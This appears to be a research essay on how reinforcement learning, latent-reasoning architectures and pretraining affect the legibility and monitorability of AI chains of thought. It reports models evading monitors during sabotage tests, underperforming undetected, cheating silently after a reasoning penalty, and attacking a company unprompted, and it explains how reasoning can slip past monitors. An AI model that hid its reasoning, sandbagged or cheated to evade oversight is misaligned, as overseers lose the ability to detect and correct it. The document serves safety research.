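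### How Sullivan and Koller define drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where *x* is a problem, *z* a chain of thought and *y* an answer. *P* is the probability that people would write that chain and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. This is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model. Nobody can calculate *P*, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for direct measurement.

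This definition averages over what people write, so its value is high when the model no longer writes things that people would. A KL penalty is instead high when the model writes things that its reference model would not, because it averages over what the model writes.

Suppose people use each of two equally clear sentences half the time, but a model uses the first with probability 0.999. Its drift is

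$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}\approx 2.8\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. As the model's probability of using the first sentence approaches 1, its drift grows without limit, even though everything it writes is fluent and clear.

Now suppose another model writes gibberish 90% of the time and splits the other 10% equally between the two sentences. Each sentence is then a tenth as likely as in human writing, so the drift is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. By this definition, the model that mostly writes gibberish has drifted less than the one that repeats a clear sentence.

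Reinforcement learning often makes a model repeat itself in this way. *DAPO* reports that in initial attempts, a model's answers to the same question became nearly identical. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao and Pehlevan, 2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of text and found that reinforcement learning consistently made one style of output dominant, amplifying patterns from the pretraining data. Both changes would count as drift under the formal definition, though neither necessarily makes the reasoning harder to read.

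### What the three theorems prove

The first theorem concerns outcome-based reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as any sequence of models, starting from a given one, in which the expected reward never falls. They prove that

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

where "sup" means the upper limit over all such sequences. In other words, the reward permits unlimited drift.

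For each problem, the proof uses a response made up of the chain of thought that people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It then mixes the starting model with one that always gives this response. As the response takes a larger share of the mixture, the reward rises and the chains that people would write become rarer. If the starting model matched human language exactly, a 99% share would mean a drift of about 4.6 nats, and a 99.99% share about 9.2.

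But the proof also works for the chain of thought that people are most likely to write, so a model that always gave the standard textbook solution would have unlimited drift too. The theorem also leaves out how training finds a better model, including the difficulty of reinforcing a code that the model never tries. Sullivan and Koller state that reinforcement learning permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it, and they cite RL's Razor as a reason to expect little drift in many cases.

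The second theorem covers supervised training, which they represent as a sequence of models whose fit to a set of examples never gets worse. Here there is a finite number γ such that

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)\le\gamma$$

The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so a model that has to keep fitting them can't drift arbitrarily far from it. However, the limit may be too high to matter in practice. The formula for γ includes the largest value, over all possible solutions, of how often people would write a solution divided by how often it would appear among the examples. If people write some solution once in a million times and its probability among the examples is e⁻⁵⁰, this value is at least 5 × 10¹⁵. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run can drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

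The third theorem is the most worrying for anyone who wants to keep reasoning readable. For every cap ε on drift, there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher expected reward *R*:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}R(\pi)$$

The reason is that the best possible model always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so by this definition a model that never does is infinitely far from human language. Any model under a cap on this distance could gain some reward by becoming slightly more like this best model.

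Suppose people solve a problem correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes correct and incorrect solutions exactly as people do but is correct 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43 nats. At 99.9% accuracy, the drift is about 0.88 nats. A cap of 0.43 nats would therefore limit this model to 99% accuracy, while a cap of 0.88 would allow 99.9%, even though all of its drift comes from making fewer mistakes and its correct solutions are as readable as a person's.

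Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model answers correctly after reasoning that usually misleads people, the reasoning has changed meaning. But a model can also improve by writing, in ordinary English, correct reasoning that few people would think of, as a student does after learning to solve a hard problem. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their broader suggestion that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

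### Training the same models in two ways

Sullivan and Koller used versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They chose base models, which have had only pretraining, so that post-training on reasoning wouldn't confuse the results. School arithmetic is difficult for models this small, so easy problems could stand in for the hard tasks given to frontier models. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with written solutions.

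They trained each model with supervised learning on the solutions and, separately, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. For reinforcement learning, they used the DAPO algorithm with at least 64 attempts per problem, because the base models so rarely succeeded.

To estimate legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models read each partial chain without seeing the problem and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. They then plotted the difference in legibility between the two training methods at each cut and calculated the area under the curve. A negative area means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

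| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference when other runs of the same model read the chains | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

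Reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. The supervised Llama and Gemma models were also more accurate, so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison with supervised versions from earlier in training that were about as accurate as the models trained with reinforcement learning. The legibility gap remained. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their reasoning by replacing chains of thought with ones of similar length from other problems. This made the models much less likely to give their original answers.

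The size of the gap is harder to judge. The areas seem to be calculated with each step between cuts as one unit wide, because Qwen's 0.56 would otherwise require an implausible average difference of over 60 percentage points. If so, Llama's −0.24 is an average difference of less than 3 points, although the gap should be wider near the end of the chain, where guessing the answer becomes possible.

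The sample solutions are also intelligible. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. A Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning first correctly calculates that Amy has 70 friends. It then computes 50 + 50 = 100, a useful step that it mislabels as "Lily's total friends", and adds 20 to get the right answer, 120.

This could be a shift in meaning or a weak model's mistake, and supervised training produced similar mistakes. In a problem about a traffic jam, a supervised Gemma model wrote "15 - 15 = 5" and also got the right answer. Examples like these show what drift might look like, but they don't show that a model consistently used a label in a new way.

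### Other explanations for the difference in legibility

The experiment compares two ways of training a model but doesn't measure how legible the model's reasoning was beforehand. A negative score could mean that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow, that supervised training made it easier, or both. The second explanation is quite plausible because supervised training taught the models to write like the GSM8K solutions, and the models that judged legibility may have been trained on many solutions in a similar style.

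The test's results also depend on more than wording. The test is based partly on the method in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which gives weaker models part of a solution and tests whether they can finish it. That method was designed to measure how much of its work a model shows, so its developers checked whether a chain's length or an early appearance of the answer could explain their scores. Either might also affect the results here. For instance, before calculating anything in a problem about buying shoes for three children, one Llama model restated in circular wording that each child gets two pairs. Repetition like this can delay the numbers a reader needs without changing what any word means.

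Sullivan and Koller also tested whether separate runs drift in the same direction by replacing the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another's text than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own usage, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on the same problems will be a good monitor.

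This is a useful warning, but the comparison favored the supervised runs because all five imitated the same written solutions. The reinforcement learning runs had no shared solutions to copy, so they could differ from one another without moving far from ordinary English. Qwen's runs were much more intelligible to one another after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, perhaps because they had all converged on a style that was already common in pretraining. Under the formal definition, that narrowing could itself count as drift.

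### Whether new tasks cause drift

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. If a base model can already solve a problem, reinforcement learning only has to make its successful behaviour more frequent. If it can't, the model has to discover new behaviour, and new uses of language may develop along with it. This would weaken the case for lock-in, because developers most need reinforcement learning on tasks that models can't yet do and for which few written solutions exist.

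Qwen fits the first case. After answering a question, the base models went on to write and answer new ones, and the grader marked only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop there. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn about the arithmetic itself.

However, comparing three models can't isolate the effect of novelty, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen also differ in their pretraining data and the task was familiar only to Qwen. Novelty also doesn't explain why Gemma showed a smaller gap than Llama, since the task was least familiar to Gemma at the start. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. That is reasonable, but it means they expect little drift on both easy and very hard tasks, which makes their hypothesis difficult to refute without a measure of difficulty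 chosen in advance.

The task may also not have been new to Llama. If every problem were equally hard, a model that succeeds 8% of the time would solve 99.5% of them at least once in 64 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, but reinforcement learning could only improve the model on problems it sometimes solved. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore have come from using existing abilities more reliably, as Wu and colleagues found in larger models.

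Evidence from a larger model also complicates the hypothesis. Training with DAPO took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from almost no correct answers on AIME problems to 50%, so the task was new to it by the same standard that made arithmetic new to Llama. Yet in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team found that this training had left the model's probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in its text, even without a KL penalty. Where the probabilities changed, the model mostly chose differently among words that were already likely. Supervised training changed the probabilities at far more positions.

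These results show that a model can improve greatly on hard problems without developing a new vocabulary. They don't rule out shifts in meaning, since a model can use an old word in a new way without the word becoming less predictable. A better test of the hypothesis would be to train one base model on several sets of problems, from familiar to nearly impossible, and compare its reasoning before and after each. Sullivan and Koller used only GSM8K because they found no other dataset with written solutions that all three models could learn from, and they plan to add more datasets.

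### What it costs to limit drift

Sullivan and Koller did not test their third theorem, so their experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when its drift is limited. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give some idea of this loss in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics and measured how well a frozen copy of the original model could predict its reasoning. The table gives the share of problems each version solved at least once in four attempts, and how poorly the frozen copy predicted its text.

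| Training | Problems solved | Surprise per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| With a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Ordinary training, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The weak penalty made no clear difference. The strong penalty made the reasoning more predictable but reduced the success rate by more than five points. Stopping ordinary training earlier made the reasoning just as predictable and lowered the success rate by only about half as much.

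In tandem training, the model and the frozen copy write each attempt together. At the start of each new word, a random choice decides which of them writes next. The reward depends on the answer they reach together, so the model does better if its partner can continue its reasoning. Tandem training achieved most of the strong penalty's gain in predictability while reducing the success rate by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) had earlier used a weaker partner in the same way to make a model use less jargon on GSM8K problems.

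Other evidence suggests that developers can limit drift with little or no loss of performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small-model experiment in which rewarding accuracy alone eliminated the model's language consistency, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek's similar reward for R1 reduced performance only slightly.

These results are compatible with the third theorem, which shows that a looser cap always allows some gain but doesn't establish its size. The experiment's measures are also narrower than the theorem's. Jiao and colleagues measured predictability to the original model, not to people, and a partner that already wrote in a dialect would reward the new model for continuing it.

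## Latent reasoning by design: Coconut, Huginn and GPT-6 Astra

A model that drifts into a dialect still has to write something, because a transformer has no other way to carry a result from its upper layers back to its lowest ones. Developers can remove that need by changing the architecture. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds a network's internal numbers back in where a word would normally go. Huginn, a model from 2025, runs its internal numbers through the same layers many times before choosing each word. OpenAI has since reportedly used a form of Huginn's method in GPT-6 Astra.

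### How Coconut replaces written steps

Each pass through a transformer ends with a vector, or list of numbers, at the top layer. The model uses this vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one token, and starts the next pass from that token. Coconut, the method introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), skips the choice of a token and copies the top layer's vector straight to the bottom layer as the next input. Special markers switch the model into this mode and back to ordinary words.

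Hao and colleagues had no solutions written in vectors to train on, so they started with solutions written in text and removed the steps in stages. They used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. For an arithmetic problem with a three-step solution, the stages were as follows.

| Stage | What comes after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 vectors, step 2, step 3, answer |
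| 2 | 4 vectors, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 vectors, answer |

At each stage, training scored only the remaining words, so a vector didn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced, as long as it helped the model predict those words.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on school arithmetic and on logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed statements such as "every rompus is a gorpus", and the model had to find the chain of statements that led to one of two conclusions.

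| Method | Arithmetic | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual stages, with a blank filler token in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On arithmetic, Coconut gained about two thirds as much accuracy as written steps did, using about 8 vectors and tokens per problem instead of 25. On the logic puzzles, it was far more accurate than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. When they made the model return to words partway through a puzzle, its probabilities were spread over several possible next steps.

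The last row of the table weakens this explanation. The model solved almost as many puzzles with a blank filler token, which carries no information from one pass to the next, as it did with vectors. Most of the gain on these puzzles therefore seems to come from gradually removing the written steps, which taught the model to do the search within its layers. The vectors made a clear difference only on arithmetic, where writing the steps out still worked best.

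### How Huginn repeats its layers

Coconut passes a vector from one position in the text to the next. Huginn instead repeats some of its layers at each position, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers, *P*, turn the text *x* into vectors. Four more, *R*, form a core that the model repeats *r* times, and the last two, *C*, produce the probabilities *p* for the next token:

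$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The starting state *s*₀ is random noise. The core receives *e* again at every repetition, so that information about the text isn't lost. With 32 repetitions, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repetitions at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run.

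Huginn solved none of a set of school arithmetic problems when it ran its loop once, and 34.8% when it ran it 32 times, or 42.1% under more lenient marking. Partway through training, it was about five times as accurate as a model with the same layers and training text but no loop. Ordinary models at the time with twice as many parameters, trained on several times as much text, did much better. Huginn therefore showed that loops can partly make up for a small number of layers, but not what they would add to a leading model.

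Huginn also wrote out a chain of thought on these problems, and the loops gave it more computation before each word.

### How much a model loses by choosing a word

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that words can carry much less information than a model's internal vectors. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while Huginn's internal vector has 5,280 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 84,000 bits in total. By this measure, converting the vector into a token loses 99.98% of its capacity.

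This exaggerates the loss, because a transformer can also use the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens. When it processes a new token, its 50th layer can use whatever its 49th layer produced for all the previous ones. But the lower layers can use the top layer's results only through the output token, so the narrow channel affects only results from the late layers.

Models also use very little of the 17 bits. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment on tandem training, the trained model's reasoning had an average surprisal of 0.129 nats per token under the original model, or less than a fifth of a bit. Most tokens in a chain of thought are therefore almost completely predictable from the ones before. If models were short of room, we would expect them to pack more information into each token.

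But a predictable token can still be useful. The "804" after "478 + 326 =" gives a perfect calculator no information, yet a model that has written it down can start its next step from the result instead of working it out. Counting bits doesn't capture this benefit. A better measure is how many operations a model can perform in sequence before it has to write something, which is the limit that Coconut and Huginn remove or raise.

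### The costs of leaving text

Suppose a network has 100 layers and a training passage has 1,000 tokens. A transformer can run each layer on all the tokens at once, so it needs 100 successive steps. If processing each token required the top-layer vector of the previous one, the same passage would take 100,000 successive steps. The total arithmetic would be the same, but most of the hardware would be idle most of the time.

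Coconut needs an extra training pass for each vector it uses. With six vectors, training takes seven successive passes, compared with one for written text. Looping requires much less sequential computation. If the 100-layer network ran all its layers twice, it could process every token in parallel in each round, and the passage would take 200 successive steps.

Losing parallelism is mainly an obstacle to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model already writes its attempts one token at a time, so there is less speed to lose. A developer can also pretrain a model on text and introduce vectors afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did. Arike's sweet-spot argument relies partly on the difficulty of switching to latent reasoning, which these points reduce, especially now that developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

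Repeating a block also makes training less stable. If the block enlarges an error by 10% each time, 32 repetitions multiply it by 1.1³², or about 21. If it shrinks a useful signal by 10% each time, only about 3% remains. Geiping and colleagues had two large training runs fail before the third succeeded. In one, Huginn's core produced nearly the same vector for every token in a passage. In the other, the core learned to ignore the result of the previous repetition, so repeating it had no benefit. They solved these problems with a much lower learning rate and extra steps that keep the numbers in a normal range.

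The lack of latent text to learn from was an obstacle for Coconut. When trained without the gradual stages, it did worse on arithmetic than a model that answered immediately, which supports the idea that human text is hard to replace. However, Hao and colleagues needed the written steps only during training, and the finished model no longer wrote them. A developer with a large stock of written reasoning could likewise use it to train a model to reason without writing.

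Vectors are also easier to train than a private code made of words, which training can reinforce only if the model happens to produce it. A vector's numbers can change by any small amount, so the training procedure can calculate which change to each number would improve the later answer, and make that change directly. Redwood Research considers this an especially likely way for intermediate steps to become hard to monitor, because the changes needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Reinforcement learning on text, by contrast, mostly searches among variations on what pretraining taught.

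### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the number of operations a model can perform one after another without producing anything readable in between. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed the measure in 2026, defining it as the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through an "interpretable bottleneck", such as a written token.

Redwood Research has worked out a version that a developer can calculate before training begins. It breaks the computation into elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

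$$D\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 h\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\big)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of values in the internal vector and *n* the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms are there because adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds.

Suppose a model has 94 layers, an internal vector of 4,096 numbers and a context window of 131,072 tokens. Each layer adds 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the model's depth, for a total of about 7,700. Arike's estimate of 470 for a model with 94 layers is much lower because it counts each matrix multiplication as one operation.

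| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with a chain of thought of any length | 7,708 |
| The same model, running all its layers twice per token | 15,416 |
| The same model, running all its layers 32 times per token | 246,656 |
| The same model, taking 1,000 Coconut-style steps | 7,708,000 |

In the first row, the length of the chain of thought doesn't affect the depth, because every written token ends one opaque path and starts another. In the last row, no written tokens interrupt the path, so each step makes it longer. For comparison, among open models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000.

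Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than an ordinary one. Redwood points out that running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 different layers once. For Huginn with 32 repetitions, the formula gives roughly 10,700, which is less than for the deepest open models that don't loop. A developer may choose looping because it requires storing fewer parameters. Looping becomes a concern when the developer keeps adding repetitions, which is much easier than adding layers. According to Redwood, even doubling a model's depth is equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

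The measure deliberately treats a written token as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned the whole chain of thought into gibberish, because Redwood wanted a number that nobody has to argue about after training. It would therefore show no problem with o3, and it can't detect words that have changed their meaning, so a low depth is evidence only against latent reasoning.

Researchers have continued to develop deeper designs. Redwood lists an "abstract" chain of thought, in which a model reasons with extra tokens that have no human meaning, and a "full-bandwidth transformer", which can pass internal numbers from token to token throughout its text. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises a passage over many rounds and carries internal numbers along with the text. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what those numbers represent, but Redwood expects this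 to become harder as models grow.

### Why moderate looping works like a gateway

A moderately looped model does more of its reasoning in vectors but still reads and writes ordinary tokens, so it connects the two much as the rotary converter connected direct and alternating current. Developers can therefore pretrain it on existing text with little loss of parallelism, and people can use existing monitors on its output.

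This removes most of the obstacles to switching away from written reasoning. A developer can also switch gradually, going from one round to two and later to four, and each increase lets the model do a little more before it has to write. With Coconut, by contrast, a developer has to give up the written steps.

Gateways can also prolong an old standard, as the rotary converter did for direct current. Two or three loops might improve performance enough that developers don't bother with something like Coconut. Whether looping preserves written reasoning or gradually replaces it depends on how many loops developers use, and the architecture doesn't limit them to two or three.

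### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the publication that the model used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

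OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", without confirming or denying that the model loops. He offered the figure as evidence that Astra, like earlier models, has to write down most of its reasoning on hard problems.

If the figure is right, Astra is much shallower than a large version of Coconut would be. In the example above, doubling the depth raises it from about 7,700 to 15,400, while a thousand latent steps raise it to 7.7 million. But we can't tell from a comparison with GPT-4, a 2023 model, how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and OpenAI hasn't published the depth of any of the three. Astra is at most twice as deep as Sol if Sol was as deep as GPT-4, but it could be four times as deep if Sol was only half as deep as GPT-4.

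On 3 September OpenAI released Astra and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It went undetected when testers told it to underperform deliberately without being caught, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect if the model has to write down its reasoning on harder ones.

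OpenAI stressed that these results came mainly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. But the problem also appears outside such tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". If Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's at the same output length, the decrease can't come only from Astra writing less.

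OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors could detect what Astra was doing. If they rely partly on its chain of thought, some of the decrease may be due to its reasoning revealing less. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

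*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about OpenAI making the technique normal and competitors copying it and taking it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident that July in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

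OpenAI's researchers thought the coverage had caused undue alarm, since the company had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

The two sides disagree more about how firm a limit "a factor of two" is than about Astra's depth. Pachocki treats looping as safe when it is moderate. The critics doubt that competing companies will keep it moderate once one of them has started. The history of standards gives the critics some support, because a gateway lets a company move gradually without anyone else's agreement. But a single release can't show that others will follow.

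It is also unclear how much looping contributed to the fall in monitorability. Redwood Research finds that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor but does not establish it. Pachocki expected monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and two months later OpenAI published a study of possible reasons.

### OpenAI's November 2026 study

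The study looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well it can change its written reasoning on request. OpenAI uses both as rough indicators of monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to reveal its plans, and one that controls what it writes may be able to leave them out.

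| Influence | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | More reasoning without written steps |
| Some changes of architecture | More reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

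Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had been more optimistic about controllability. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on ordinary questions, adding an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and one complied only 0.1% of the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

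The models couldn't change how they worded their reasoning even when asked to. This was good evidence of a strong habit, and it seemed unlikely that they could secretly disguise their reasoning. Reinforcement learning appeared to strengthen the habit. When OpenAI's researchers followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training on mathematics, the controllability of its reasoning fell by a factor of more than ten.

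According to Forkast, controllability then rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in its successor, Astra. Low controllability had previously looked like a basic feature of reasoning models.

The two studies seem to disagree about reinforcement learning, but both could be right. The OLMo model was small and was trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about style. Leading models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which reward following instructions closely, and they may apply that skill to their own reasoning. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect by giving the model many examples of reasoning in different styles. These explanations are guesses, but whether they are right matters because developers are expanding both kinds of training.

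A model's control over the wording of its reasoning is different from language drift. A model that can reason in lowercase when asked is still writing in English, and a developer could use the same ability to get plainer language. But a model that can avoid a word when asked can probably also avoid it without being asked. Its chain of thought would then stay readable but become less useful to a monitor. Lock-in to natural language does not protect against this, because the model is still writing in natural language.

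### How better pretraining reduces the need to write

The result about pretraining is the most awkward one for the idea of lock-in. OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how surprised a model is by real text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity.

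The earlier arithmetic example shows why a model with lower perplexity might need to write out less of its reasoning. Suppose a web page contains "478 + 326 = 804" without any working. A model that can't do the sum in its layers has to guess the first digit of the answer. If it gives the 8 a probability of one in nine, its loss on that digit is about 2.2 nats. A model that can do the sum might give the 8 a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.01 nats. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for learning to add without writing out the steps.

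Human text is full of such gaps. Writers state results without the calculation, put the conclusion before the argument, and leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. A model that predicts this text well has to fill in the gaps too, and it has only one pass per token to do so.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of pretrained models and how well their finished versions reason without a chain of thought. This doesn't establish that lower perplexity causes the better reasoning, because models with lower perplexity are usually also newer and larger. Larger models often have more layers, which alone would allow more hidden reasoning. But Redwood found that the depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years. If the same is true of the leading models that don't loop, most of their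 improvement must come from making better use of the layers they have.

People depend more on an ordinary standard as its installed base grows. Typists who had practised more on QWERTY, for example, had more to lose by leaving it. Pretraining on human text both increases and reduces a model's dependence on English. The model gets better at English, so it would lose more by switching to a private code, but it can also skip more of the writing. A model that skips steps has less use for English but hasn't adopted a rival standard, just as a person who adds in their head hasn't given up written numerals.

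Depth still limits what a model can do in one pass, and developers are giving models longer and harder tasks that the models can't complete without writing. We should therefore expect long chains of thought to remain on the hardest problems, but with larger steps between written lines. For monitoring, it matters most whether a harmful plan is simple enough to fit into one of those steps. The UK AI Security Institute's results on mathematics without written working suggest that the range of plans that might fit is growing.

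A company can choose not to build a looped model, or it can limit one to two loops. It can't as easily stop trying to lower perplexity, because predicting human text better is one of the main ways to make a model more capable.

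## Deliberate efforts to keep reasoning readable

In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki explains that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure during later training. A company that shows its model's reasoning to customers has to care how that reasoning looks, and may end up training the model to make it look better. A secondary reason was to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning.

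OpenAI has since tried to reward results without supervising the reasoning behind them. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. If training doesn't penalize a model for writing down a bad plan, it gives the model no incentive to leave the plan out.

This rule is meant to keep reasoning honest, but it does little to keep it in English. Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome rewards alone allow unlimited drift away from natural language. Developers can also reward the wording, as DeepSeek did with its language-consistency reward, but any direct pressure on the reasoning may also teach the model what to leave out. The rule is also becoming harder to follow because, as Pachocki points out, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers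 have to supervise many of those messages.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

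Suppose the model cheated on 20% of problems at first. It would then have cheated silently on 2.2% of problems, so about 1 in 37 chains of thought that didn't mention cheating would have led to a cheat. If cheating rose by 26%, to 25.2% of problems, silent cheats would make up 9.2% of problems, and the ratio would rise to about 1 in 9. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

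Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. In its announcement *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

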